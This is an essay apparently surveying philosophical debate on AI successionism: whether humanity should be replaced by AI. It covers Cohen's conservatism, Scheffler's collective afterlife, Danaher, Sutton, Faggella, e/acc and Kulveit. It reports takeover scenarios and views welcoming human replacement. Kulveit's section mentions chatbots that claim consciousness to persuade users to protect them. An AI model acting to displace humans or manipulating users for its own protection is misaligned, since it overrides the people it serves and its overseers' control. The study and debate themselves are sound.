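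He would want successors to be conscious, and would accept them more readily if they were clearly separate individuals instead of one enormous mind. He also hopes they would care about art and philosophy but, like Yudkowsky, doesn't expect intelligence alone to make them care.

Alexander doubts Page's prediction that humans will merge with the machines. Surgeons could implant swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects any similar period with AI to end long before anyone learns how to merge a brain with an AI.

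He would still be uneasy even if the AIs met all his conditions. He imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill us all and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own. He bets that even Page would want us to stop them if we could do it with a computer virus. He compares us to Native Americans who did not want English colonists to wipe them out, and says it would be very strange to call them racist for that.

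Up to this point Alexander sounds like Williams, but he explains the case by rights to life, liberty and property rather than by loyalty. On his view, an English settler should have sided with the Native Americans against his own countrymen. If humans sent a fleet to exterminate a peaceful alien planet, the aliens would be entitled to destroy it, whereas someone who cared only about loyalty to their own side would have to support the humans.

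Williams's collaborators can also appeal to rights. They can refuse to let wiser beings kill them on the grounds that killing innocent people is wrong, without giving any weight to species. Williams could reply that his aliens are fair-minded and must have thought of this already. Alexander would say that if they still want to kill us, they are not as superior as they think. Williams's question is much harder for someone like Singer, who would accept removing us if the consequences were good enough.

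But rights don't protect humanity from dying out peacefully. In Alexander's optimistic story, humans could still die out, perhaps because they find robot lovers more fun than real relationships. He could regard this future as basically fine because nobody forced them into it. Panickssery would still mind, because she wants there to be human descendants.

### Partiality and dignity

Most people who defend humanity against machines claim more for it than Williams or Panickssery do. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), issued in May, is a letter to the Catholic Church on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Its Latin title means "magnificent humanity". Leo signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of workers in the industrial age.

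Catholic teaching holds that every human being has a special dignity because God made humans in his image. On this view a newborn baby and a man with severe dementia have the same dignity as anyone else, whatever their mental abilities. Williams would protect them too, because they are human beings and so are we, but the Church says they have a worth that anyone ought to respect, including someone who isn't human.

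Williams discusses the history of this belief. Renaissance writers praised human excellence, and some argued that God had shown our superiority by becoming a man. Luther thought humans were wretched and fallen, but he too believed that our condition was a central concern of God. Williams accepts that if God does care especially about us, our importance is as absolute as anything could be, but he doesn't believe the premise. He disagrees with the Church more about whether anyone beyond humanity cares about us than about how to treat people.

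The difference would matter in an argument with a powerful AI. If humans may favour humans simply because they are human, an AI may favour AIs for the same kind of reason. Williams quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who thought that a tiger attacking him was in the right, and that he was also in the right to strike it down. Loyalty to humans could likewise give us a reason to fight the AI, but no argument to offer it.

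Someone who believes in human dignity can tell the AI that it would be wrong to destroy us, even if it prefers its own kind. But the AI would need a reason to agree. It might not believe in God, and if we based our dignity on reason or self-awareness instead, it could point out that it had more of both.

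## Cohen's argument for keeping a valuable thing rather than its value

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher at Oxford, argued that we have a reason to keep valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, calls this attitude conservative, but he didn't mean conservative politics. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, describes him as endorsing conservatism without abandoning socialism. Cohen's principle might give even an AI a reason to spare us.

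### A statue and a college

If a museum could melt down a fine bronze statue and use the metal to cast a slightly finer one, someone who wanted only to maximize the beauty in the world should do it. Cohen objects that this treats the old statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value" (quoted in Nebel 2021, *Conservatisms about the Valuable*). He thinks we should care about the statue as well as the beauty it holds.

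Suppose the old statue is worth 5. The museum can keep it and accept a second statue worth 5 as a gift, or it can melt the old one down and get a statue worth 10. The total is 10 either way, so a utilitarian has no preference. Cohen prefers the gift, because melting the old statue destroys something worth having.

Money is different. Nebel imagines that you pick up a ten-dollar bill a stranger dropped, just as one of your own blows into the stranger's hands. Neither of you has anything to regret, since a bill is only useful for what it buys.

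One of Cohen's favourite examples was All Souls, his Oxford college, which has fellows but no undergraduates. Suppose admitting undergraduates would make it a somewhat better institution, with nearly as much research and a lot of good teaching. A fellow who wanted to maximise value would vote for the change, but one who agreed with Cohen could accept that the new college would be better and still vote against it, because it would mean losing the existing college.

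Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing something beyond the amount of value in it. You can value it as the particular valuable thing it is, as a visitor could value All Souls after an afternoon there. You can also value it because of its special relation to you, as Cohen presumably valued the college after more than twenty years as a fellow. A chipped mug can matter to its owner in the second way even if nobody else would want it.

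Humanity can be valued in both ways. People who prefer humans out of loyalty to their own kind value humanity in the second way. But if humanity is also valuable in itself, aliens or AIs with no tie to us would have some reason to preserve it, just as a visitor has some reason not to knock down All Souls.

Nebel agrees that we should care about valuable things and not only about their value, but he doubts that this alone shows we should preserve them. If you lost one of Princess Diana's dresses while acquiring another that was just as valuable, it isn't obvious that you would have much to regret. And we may be sorry when a sandcastle disappears even if we had no reason to make it last forever.

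Others have looked for a better explanation of why we should preserve things. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, points out that people become attached to the things that make up their lives, and that breaking an attachment hurts. This is a good reason not to demolish someone's college, but it would not be a reason to preserve humanity if a generation stopped caring whether humans continued. Nebel suggests instead that we should preserve some things for their own sake, because lasting longer is good for them. This is easiest to believe about people, but Nebel is inclined to extend it to friendships, ecosystems and works of art, though he admits that others may prefer a shorter list.

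### What there is to keep in humanity

Extinction would be terrible partly because billions of people would die. But Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions will die, many horribly, even if humanity survives. The difference is that other people will outlive them. Some philosophers think this matters because of the happy lives still to come. Others think humanity is itself the sort of thing we should conserve.

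Johann Frick takes the second view. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not just for what it does for anyone. According to Finneron-Burns, Frick finds this value in human capacities such as complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons and a sense of history. He wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state and sees much less point in its survival if it only "grimly soldiers on".

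Cohen's point about the statue also applies to humanity. The statue's beauty explains why we should keep it, but a second beautiful statue doesn't save the first. Similarly, the capacities Frick mentions may explain why humanity is worth keeping. An AI might one day have all of them, but it would be a second valuable thing, so we would still lose something if it replaced us.

This assumes that an AI heir would be something other than humanity. Finneron-Burns notes that if we define humanity by its abilities and achievements, it could continue with no humans in it. The AI would then be a later stage of what Frick wants to keep. He also describes generations that start from scratch and know nothing of one another, which suggests that he values our connection with the past too. An AI raised on human history would have more of that connection than those humans would.

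### Scheffler's collective afterlife

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, also defends a kind of conservatism, but he begins with the things we are already attached to. He thinks people care far more about the survival of humanity than they realise. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) he uses "afterlife" for the lives of other people after we die. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, calls this the collective afterlife, to avoid any suggestion of heaven, and sets out the two thought experiments that Scheffler uses to show how much we depend on it:

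- **Doomsday.** You will live a long, normal life, but you know that thirty days after your death an asteroid will destroy everyone else.
- **Infertility.** As in *Children of Men*, nobody can have children any more, so the people now alive are the last.

Scheffler expects most of us to be devastated in both cases, although neither shortens our own lives. A researcher might see little point in working on a cancer cure that would take a century to find. In the infertility case, everyone we know lives a full life, so our distress can't just be worry about our families.

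Scheffler's *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018) gives four kinds of reason to care about the people who come after us. Crocker (2021), in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important*, discusses them:

- Reasons of love come from our affection for humanity.
- Reasons of interest come from our need for a future that gives our present activities a point.
- Reasons of valuation come from wanting the things we value, such as music or scholarship, to last.
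- Reasons of reciprocity come from the ways in which we and future people depend on one another.

According to Scheffler, we can't be attached to friends we haven't met or novels nobody has written, because attachment requires acquaintance. But we are attached to humanity and its practices, and most practices need new people to carry them on. Someone who loves a choir wants it to find new singers, even though she can't yet love the singers. So a conservative attachment to what already exists gives us a reason to care about the future.

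Greaves, a philosopher who reviewed the book, suspects that much of this only describes what we care about. She thinks the best explanation of why we should care is that the world will be much better if future people exist and flourish, but Scheffler hoped not to rely on that explanation. If she is right, Scheffler's argument gives no special reason to favor humans over successors who would flourish more.

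Scheffler wants a chain of human generations, each "causally related in familiar ways" to those before and after it. He doesn't care whether his own family line continues, and he rejects a purely biological view of our successors. Still, engineers who build a mind in a data centre are not producing the next generation in a familiar way, so an artificial heir would break the chain.

Crocker doubts that the chain of births is what matters. He imagines that aliens kidnap the residents of Calgary and raise their descendants in complete ignorance of human culture. The chain is unbroken, but the descendants can't continue anything we started. We might wish them well, and perhaps love them as members of our species, but Scheffler's other reasons no longer apply.

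In another of Crocker's cases, everyone is infertile and the youngest humans are in their seventies when a shipload of aliens crashes on Earth. The curious aliens are soon arguing with the old people about whether Hamlet was really mad, and one helps Bob with his beer bottle cap collection. Crocker thinks the last humans would still regret the end of their species, but much less than if human culture were ending too. If the newcomers were AI instead, he thinks almost everything would depend on whether it could be conscious.

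### Danaher's artificial offspring

John Danaher, a legal scholar at the University of Galway, goes further than Crocker and argues that we have a reason to build our successors. Danaher's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The collective afterlife helps to make our present lives meaningful.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to secure what makes our lives meaningful.
3. Artificial offspring would be more likely than biological children to give us an afterlife of the right kind.
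4. We therefore have reason to create artificial offspring.

He says other reasons could outweigh this one, and he doesn't want people to stop having children. Unlike Shiller, who wants artificial beings for the happiness they would enjoy, Danaher wants them for what they would do for us now.

Danaher's model is Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who builds a daughter called Lal. Artificial offspring would think much as we do and share many of our interests and values, but disease wouldn't threaten them. They would also be better suited to leaving the Earth, which the Sun will eventually destroy. Humans need air, water and protection from radiation in space, and die too soon for very long voyages. Artificial offspring would also spare women the burdens of pregnancy. Danaher doesn't want them to be superintelligent, because minds too different from ours might lose interest in our projects.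 So of the four imagined futures, the one with like-minded AIs could give us the afterlife he has in mind, but the one with alien AIs could not.

Danaher repeats the doomsday case to show that artificial offspring would do as well as human children. He supposes that the next generation will consist entirely of beings like Data, and that a meteor will wipe them out thirty days after you die. He expects you to feel about as much despair as in the original case. You might, but they would be the only successors you had. Someone whose only remaining relative is a distant cousin may dread the cousin's death without thinking that a cousin is as good as a daughter. Crocker's aliens are a better test, because the last humans lose human successors and gain others. If Crocker is right that the last humans would be partly consoled, artificial offspring could give us some of what Scheffler says we need.

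How much artificial offspring could give us depends on the project. They could finish a proof or go on performing Mozart, but they would have no use for a cure for cancer, since they couldn't get the disease. The same goes for much of medicine and cooking. Scheffler thinks many of our values depend on our being vulnerable. Danaher replies that artificial beings would still face accidents, violence and power failures. But beings that feared power failures and never illness might have little use for much of what people now spend their lives on.

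Another difficulty is whether artificial offspring would be conscious. Danaher argues that we can infer that other people are conscious only from how they behave, so we should judge artificial offspring by the same standard. He thinks the chance that they feel nothing should worry us no more than the chance that future humans feel nothing. But with humans we have more evidence than behaviour, because each of us knows that our own brain is conscious and other people's brains are very like it.

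### Plastic plants and better forests

In 2026 Rudolf Laine, who writes as L Rudolf L, published a parable against successionism. Someone walking through a forest meets a man who offers a "much forestier forest", with plastic plants and drones instead of birds. The walker says real plants grow, smell nice and rustle in the wind. The man answers that nanotechnology could give plastic plants all these properties to a greater degree, and calls the walker a backward hominid for objecting.

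Laine argues that we can't list everything we like about a forest, let alone about love or happiness. If somebody increased the properties we had named without limit, something we had forgotten to name would probably disappear. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile.

One commenter replied that a plastic forest would obviously be worse, and asked how hard Laine had tried to imagine a better forest. The commenter's own superforest has trees as tall as redwoods, some bearing peaches and others walnuts, with natural handholds for climbing and walkways between them. Glowing mushrooms light the paths at night, the wolves and bears never attack anyone, and there are no mosquitoes. The commenter wouldn't replace every forest on Earth with this one, because variety is valuable too, but would happily replace many of the poorer ones.

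Laine's parable is much weaker against this forest. It is a warning that people who promise improvements may leave out something important, but it doesn't show that they must. A second commenter thought the man with the plastic plants was clearly right and couldn't work out what his opponent believed. The commenter doubted that anyone thought it was impossible to improve a forest.

Cohen's principle could explain the stroller's objection. The stroller could admit that the superforest would be better and still want to keep this forest, as someone can admit that another statue would be finer and still want to keep the one they have. The objection would then hold even if the engineers forgot nothing. But it would no longer be decisive, because the stroller would have to say how much better a new forest must be to justify replacing this one.

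### How much better a replacement must be

Cohen accepted that the reason to conserve valuable things has limits, but he didn't specify them. Harry quotes his warning that readers should not expect him to say how far we should honour the truth in conservatism when it conflicts with other truths. Cohen called conservatism "an expensive taste" because it means giving up some value to avoid giving up valuable things.

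Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the collection that includes Cohen's essay, states the rule as a formula. Let x be the value of the existing thing, y the value of its possible replacement, and Δ(x) the extra weight the first thing gets because it exists. We should replace it only if

y − x > Δ(x).

Suppose a college is worth 10 and gets an extra 3 because it already exists. A reform that would produce a college worth 12 isn't good enough, but one that would produce a college worth 14 is.

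Now suppose the fellows mistakenly choose the reform worth 12. Once the new college exists, it also gets an extra 3 and counts for 15. The fellows should then keep it rather than switch to the reform worth 14, even though they should have chosen that reform in the first place. They may even be glad of the mistake, because the old college counted for only 13.

Nebel makes a similar point with a reform in which All Souls hosts kindergarten parties and becomes a Christian rock record label. If the fellows could undo this the next morning, Cohen would surely want them to, but his principle gives them a reason to preserve the record label. Similarly, if AIs replaced humanity and were valuable in themselves, Cohen's principle would then give a reason to preserve them. The principle could help us argue against the replacement beforehand, but afterwards it would give nobody a reason to bring us back.

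Some of the proposed successors would also be much more than "somewhat better". In the earlier energy example, digital minds got 360 times as much well-being as humans from the same resources. If a human future is worth 1, its extra weight would have to be at least 359 to justify keeping everything for ourselves. Such a large weight looks more like a refusal to consider anything else than a bias towards existing things.

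But a conservative only needs humanity to continue, and leaving humans the 0.01% in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would lower the total of 360 by only about 0.04. If this smaller humanity is still what we wanted to conserve, an extra weight of about 0.04 is enough to justify keeping it. Cohen's principle is therefore a poor argument for keeping AIs out of the universe, but a much better one against letting humanity die out to make a little more room for them.

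Bader thinks Cohen was wrong to give existing things extra value at all. If the maximiser's mistake is to treat a statue as a container of value, putting more value in the container doesn't correct it. Bader would rather say that existing things have a status we must respect. That avoids the odd arithmetic of the college example, but it makes it even harder to say when we should accept a better replacement.

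### Slow change

A bias towards existing things allows progress, because we can change many things without destroying them. A college that installs central heating, for example, is still the same college. Scheffler argues that humans have always experimented and invented new ways of living, so anyone who wants to conserve humanity should want that to continue rather than freeze our culture.

Gradual change doesn't guarantee that a thing survives, though. If foresters replaced each dying tree with a plastic one, the forest would change very little in any year, but after a few centuries it would be entirely plastic. Artificial children could replace human ones just as gradually. To judge whether humanity had survived, we would have to know what humanity is, and Cohen's principle doesn't define it. If the artificial children kept our values, humanity would have survived by the value criterion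 but not by the kind criterion.

### Keeping people or making new ones

Cohen's principle most clearly protects things that exist, and future people don't exist yet. As Bader explains, Cohen extends the principle to things that will exist whatever we do, but neither human children nor AIs are certain to exist, because we decide which comes next. So a person who wants to conserve only the people now alive has no reason to prefer the children. If medicine could stop ageing, that person might want us to live for centuries and never have children.

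Frick avoids this by arguing for conserving humanity as a whole, which already exists. In *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, Frick (2014) agrees with Narveson that we have no moral reason to create people just because they would be happy. He compares having children to making promises. You should keep any promise you make, but that gives you no reason to make more promises just so you can keep them. He still thinks we can have a moral reason to want humanity to survive.

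The difference shows in a choice between two futures. In one, ten billion people live in each of a hundred generations. In the other, a trillion people live at once and are the last generation. Both contain a trillion lives, so if the lives are equally good, someone who only adds up happiness has no reason to prefer either. Frick can prefer the first because humanity lasts longer in it.

Finneron-Burns objects that conserving humanity still requires new humans. We can look after the Great Sphinx of Giza without building another, but people die, so humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees keep growing. This gives us a reason to have some children but not as many as possible, though it is unclear how many are enough. She thinks one surviving couple who could barely feed themselves would be human but would not be humanity. Shiller's token population might be large enough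 to keep the species going, but to count as humanity it would also have to flourish and preserve more of human life than a museum could.

On this view, parents would be having children partly for humanity's sake, and they might reasonably refuse. In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging our species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. Impartial reasons might support survival for a while, but he expects that they will eventually favour a faster end. The last humans could then face a tragic choice between the projects they love and what is impartially best. If they no longer had such projects, most of the reason to prolong the species would already be gone.

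## Sutton, Faggella and the present case for AI successors

Cohen and Frick give reasons for keeping humanity, but Richard Sutton thinks something will take its place whatever our reasons are. Sutton is a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a machine finds out by trial and error which actions bring it reward. He received the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In September 2025 he explained his view to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview mostly about why he considers large language models a dead end. He argues as follows:

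1. No government or organisation can decide for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans whom AI has augmented.

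Patel accepted all four steps, but the first and last are open to doubt. Against the first, countries have, without a world government, phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI would be harder to restrain, because manufacturers had substitutes for those chemicals, while a country that gave up superintelligence would have no substitute for it. Against the last, the most intelligent people alive don't run the world. That step is more convincing when the gap in intelligence is very large, like the one between humans and chimpanzees.

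Sutton's conclusion also covers very different futures. If augmented humans inherit the world, they will descend from us by transformation, and someone who holds the lineage criterion may have no objection. The argument only predicts succession. Sutton said it could turn out well or badly, so he needs further reasons for encouraging people to "think positively about it".

### From copying to design

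One of Sutton's reasons is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building an intelligent machine would mean they had succeeded. His other reason depends on taking the point of view of the universe instead of thinking as a human, which Williams denied that anyone could do. From that point of view, Sutton sees four great stages: dust formed stars, stars made planets, life arose on the planets, and life is now giving rise to designed beings.

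Sutton calls living things replicators. Two parents can produce a new intelligent being without understanding how intelligence works. Engineers who did understand it could change it deliberately and much faster, and their AIs could design further AIs, so nothing would need to be copied. The physicist Max Tegmark made a similar distinction in his book *Life 3.0*, as Shapiro (2026) recounts in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*. Genes mostly determine how insects live, humans can also learn and pass on what they know, and machines could redesign their bodies as well as their minds.

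Today's AI doesn't fit Sutton's description very well. Engineers design how a system learns, but they are still rather like parents in that they understand only part of what it has learned.

Sutton's account of progress in AI also makes it harder to see the machines as heirs to human culture. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that methods which build in human knowledge work well at first but then lose to methods that rely on more computing power. AlphaZero, for instance, learned Go without data from human games and became stronger than its predecessor, AlphaGo. Sutton expects language models, which learn from human writing, to lose in the same way to machines that learn from their own experience.

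If he is right, Moravec and Hanson lose much of their reason for calling the machines ours, which was that the machines would inherit our culture. A machine that learned from experience would still pick up some human habits by living among us. But it would keep the habits that helped it earn reward, which might not include the ones we care about most.

### Offspring by choice

Sutton doesn't rely on inheritance, though. He told Patel that we could regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or decide they are not us and be horrified. "It's our choice," he said, though he admitted it was strange to call something a choice when people feel so strongly about it.

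We can argue about whether a machine meets any of the three criteria, such as holding our values or descending from us, but we can't settle the argument by deciding that it does. Sutton may have adoption in mind, since a couple who adopt make a child theirs by choosing to. But they have reasons for their choice, such as wanting to bring up a child who needs parents. Sutton says we may adopt the AIs but gives no reason to do so.

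Patel doubted that counting AIs as part of humanity would help. He pointed out that Nazis were human, and that we would be very worried about handing power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis. His example is a historical version of the repellent humans in one of the four imagined futures, and he judges it by the value criterion.

Sutton replied that most people have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons or governments anyway. He added that how we feel about change depends on how we feel about the present, which he thinks is "pretty bad". Patel answered that a Russian in the 1900s who was tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change the Bolsheviks offered before supporting them.

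Sutton then warned against feeling entitled to have things always go our way because we were here first. He finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist on a particular future for the world, since other people want different ones and will fight for them. He would rather people worked on their own goals and looked after their families. This is sensible advice for most of us, but a company that builds a superintelligence is already shaping the future for everyone else, so the advice seems to apply to AI companies first.

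Patel suggested a more modest aim, based on how people bring up children. He said parents shouldn't plan for their son to be president and their daughter to run Intel, but can try to give both good values in case they ever hold power. Sutton asked whether there were "universal values that we can all agree on". Patel didn't think so, but he said parents teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm without settling what true morality is.

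Sutton raised no objection, and added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This is hard to reconcile with his four steps. He thinks succession is inevitable partly because nobody can stop it on everyone's behalf, so it would also come to people who had refused it.

Earlier in the interview, Sutton was much more worried about another kind of takeover. He imagined an AI that sends out copies of itself to learn about, say, Indonesia, and then reads what they have learned back into its own mind. That material might contain viruses or hidden goals that could "warp you and change you", and he thought this could destroy the AI's mind. If an AI has good reason to guard against goals that are not its own, humanity seems to have a similar reason, and it is not obvious why only humans should be called entitled for acting on it.

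### Faggella's flame

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher who hosts a podcast called The Trajectory, is more selective about which AIs should succeed us. He wants people to build a "Worthy Successor", which Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes as an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace us. His main essay on the subject is subtitled "The Purpose of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what human minds can do), according to his notes to the interview *Anders Sandberg*. In a conversation recorded in January 2026, he and the journalist Robert Wright (2026) discussed successions to avoid.

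For Faggella, a worthy successor would have to be conscious and to spread and enrich conscious life more than humans can. He compares consciousness to a flame, meaning the capacity for experience and moral value, which he says may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. In his view, humanity is a torch that carries this flame, but perhaps not the best one. An AI might carry it much further and create kinds of bliss and value that we could never imagine.

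Some of Faggella's guests accept only part of this. The astronomer Martin Rees, in *Martin Rees*, would have humanity step aside only if its successors were conscious. Carlsmith, who has written about Hanson's view of our descendants, instead describes the successor in *Joe Carlsmith* as a wiser civilisation that uses AI.

Faggella's comparison has a gap, because a candle keeps burning after it lights another. If consciousness is so precious, we have a reason to create more conscious beings, but it takes another argument to show that humanity should end. Shiller supplies one, arguing that resources are limited and that artificial beings would make better use of them.

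Faggella also refuses to tie morality to the human form. He told an audience in New York that we could tie our moral hopes forever "to 23 chromosomes" (humans have 23 pairs), or we could ask "the cosmic questions". According to Laine, who wrote the parable of the plastic forest, Faggella dismisses the hope of keeping humans in charge as an "Eternal Hominid Kingdom". Sigal Samuel, who reported on the New York event for Vox and strongly opposes successionism, grants that our form has never been fixed. For example, farming changed our ancestors' diet, which reshaped their jaws.

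This is a fair point against the kind criterion, but many people who fear AI don't hold that criterion. Yudkowsky would gladly accept a galaxy of strange beings without chromosomes, as long as they had sympathy and could get bored. To disagree with him, Faggella has to say what those beings would care about.

### Value as such, or our values

Faggella wants to see more of what he calls "potentia". In Spinoza's philosophy, the term means a thing's power to act and to go on existing. Shapiro, a commentator who once shared Faggella's view and now rejects it, says that as far as he can tell, Faggella means "the spark of life" and believes we have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

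None of this mentions our values. Faggella asks whether the future would contain a great deal of value, including kinds we have never dreamed of. The alien AIs among the four imagined futures fail the shared-values criterion, but Faggella could still count them as worthy successors if they were conscious and flourishing. He could therefore conclude that the future would be good without showing that the successors were ours.

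The two questions are closer if, as Bostrom suggests in "Transhumanist Values", we can already value things we have never encountered. If Faggella means that we would come to love what the AIs love, he is using the loosest reading of the value criterion. But if he means that their lives would be valuable even if no human could ever see why, he is no longer using the value criterion, and it is unclear how anyone could recognise a worthy successor before handing over the world to it.

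Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. Faggella could accept this, since the AIs' bliss would be valuable to the AIs. Her objection works better against the claim that the universe prefers the AIs. If the universe has no preference, people have to decide how much they value the AIs' happiness compared with their own survival.

Laine objects that any general measure of value becomes absurd when somebody maximises it. Suppose we value complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that would print it. Random letters can't be abbreviated, so each takes about 4.7 bits to record (log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7). English is more predictable, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that it needs only about one bit a letter. A million random letters are therefore more than four times as complex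 as a million letters of Dickens, and the most complex universe would be full of noise.

Other measures are no better. Entropy, roughly disorder, is highest when everything has dispersed into a cloud of gas. Minimizing entropy instead would give us a universe at absolute zero in which nothing moves. Laine thinks that "intelligence" escapes this kind of objection only because nobody can define it precisely, and that Faggella avoids the objection by inventing his own term.

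Laine also applies Faggella's outlook to love. In an essay about AI partners, Faggella favours virtual girlfriends who inspire men to concentrate and work harder. Laine thinks that if a moral theory is wrong about love, we shouldn't trust it about galaxies.

One of Laine's readers replied that potentia doesn't belong on the list with entropy. The reader took potentia to mean life growing more complex in ways that respect human individuality. The reader also denied that Faggella's interviews are based on the assumption that AIs will take our place, and thought they were about what kind of process should govern the future, which might be a democracy or something nobody has thought of yet.

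This makes potentia more attractive, but only because it builds in respect for individual people, which humans already value. With that condition, potentia is close to the value criterion, and an AI that let humanity die out would have trouble meeting it. The reader was careful not to speak for Faggella, who told his New York audience that we might not be the best carriers of the flame.

Another reader argued that a successionist need not maximise anything. In fifty years, someone might know an AI so compassionate, intelligent and poetic that they would rather it carried on after them than have children. Their preference would rest on ordinary feelings about what makes a person admirable. Laine's objection doesn't apply to this case, but the case doesn't help Faggella much either, because the person would be choosing the AI for qualities that people already love.

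A third reader gave no weight to descent. He said that humans ten thousand years from now would be no more "us" than AIs would be, because he expected neither to share his values on the points that mattered to him.

### An evening in New York

Faggella spoke at an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. According to Vox, attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Samuel could name only the keynote speakers. One of them, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to be a tool that helps humans flourish. Faggella called him brave and told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

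Over drinks afterwards, the guests disagreed with one another too. Some were transhumanists who wanted some version of humanity to continue, while others hoped for descendants who would leave humanity behind altogether. A biologist wanted AI to work out how humans should merge with it. He said people should then "take it off the leash" and let it direct its own evolution and ours. He expected only a select group of humans to make the transition.

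A researcher from one of the major AI companies went further. He was okay "on the cosmic level" with no humans surviving, because companies had trained the AIs on human text, so in a sense the human spirit would live on.

The researcher was using a very undemanding version of the lineage criterion, in which culture counts as descent. A library also contains human text, but few people would feel that humanity had survived if only its libraries remained. He could answer that an AI does something with what it reads, but a machine can also learn from our books how to manipulate us. And if Sutton is right about language models, the AIs that eventually take over may have learned very little from the text he places his hope in.

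The biologist's plan is closer to what Torres (2026) describes in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*. Torres complains that the label "AI successionism" hides a larger group in Silicon Valley who reject AI successors but still want posthumans to displace our species. They hope to become these posthumans themselves, with an aligned superintelligence helping them merge with machines or upload their minds. Judged by lineage, they are trying to survive, whereas the AI company's researcher is content to be remembered. Torres thinks this difference matters less than the outcome both groups want, which is a world without humans as we know them.

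In *Why I am not a successionist*, Panickssery complains that a large fraction of people who work on AI safety would accept humanity's replacement by a sufficiently advanced and aligned AI, and would even prefer it to a slower future in which our own descendants settled the planets. She would find this very worrying if she didn't think the risk of an AI catastrophe was low.

### The universe and the bootloader

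Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, relies on neither kinship nor shared values. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Based Beff Jezos, founded it in 2022. Vox reports that he calls it a "meta-religion" with faith in the universe's drive towards ever more intelligent systems, and that he thinks people should help by developing AI as fast as possible. He has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The investor Marc Andreessen has listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints".

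Like Verdon, Yudkowsky doesn't mind what the new beings are made of, but he minds what they would care about, whereas Verdon trusts the universe's general direction. That trust needs some defence, because physicists also expect the universe to run down until nothing can live in it, and nobody proposes to speed this up. One writer who sympathises with e/acc but wants it to be more humane argues that we are part of the universe, so its will must include ours.

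Elon Musk has expressed a similar idea by comparing humans to a bootloader, the small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and then has nothing more to do. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence. A year later, he was still taking humanity's side at the party where Larry Page called him a "specieist". But on 5 October 2026 he posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

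People viewed the post more than five million times within days, Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. In it, Musk counts it as success for humanity if superintelligence spreads, and he sets no condition on what it should value. Many took him to mean that superintelligence should replace our species, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. Musk doesn't quite say that, and he might expect humans to go to the stars in some form too, since he founded the brain-chip company Neuralink to help people merge with AI.

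### Why such ideas spread

In 2025 Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, tried to explain why people come to believe in succession. He thinks they are dangerously wrong, but he set that question aside. His explanation starts from a theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. People also feel discomfort when two of their beliefs conflict, and they welcome an idea that removes the conflict.

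Kulveit thinks people who build advanced AI face an especially painful conflict. Like nearly everyone, they want to be the heroes of their own stories, yet most of them know the arguments that AI could end in catastrophe and still work to make it more powerful. They may also be sad that machines will outdo them, or afraid of ending up on the wrong side of history. Successionism offers relief from all of this, because if AI is our rightful heir, building it is noble and the end of human importance is a kind of success.

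Kulveit thinks such a belief can arise without anyone designing it, as people recombine ideas already in circulation, such as contempt for human failings, concern for the rights of AIs, and claims to know where history is going. The combinations that soothe the most people spread furthest. AIs may spread them too, because a chatbot that claims to be conscious and forms a bond with its user can persuade the user to protect it. He admits that successionism is one of the less common ways to resolve the conflict. More people tell themselves that the risk is small, or that it is better for the good guys to build AI first.

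Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable and Musk's description of humanity as a bootloader for digital superintelligence both fit this account. But a comforting belief can still be true. The fact that flying is safe, for example, comforts people who are afraid of it.

Several of Kulveit's readers noticed that his method can also be applied to his own side. One repeated the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy believing in AI catastrophe because it makes them feel they know a momentous secret. Another wondered whether a very high estimate of the danger might be comforting, since further bad news would hardly hurt. A third doubted that most successionists had ever felt the fear and sadness that Kulveit thinks they are escaping.

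Kulveit answered that questions about ultimate value are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any view, and therefore tend to adopt reasons that suit what they already believe. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he had in mind. The philosopher Shiller has argued at length for replacement, but for a gentle and voluntary kind that differs considerably from e/acc.

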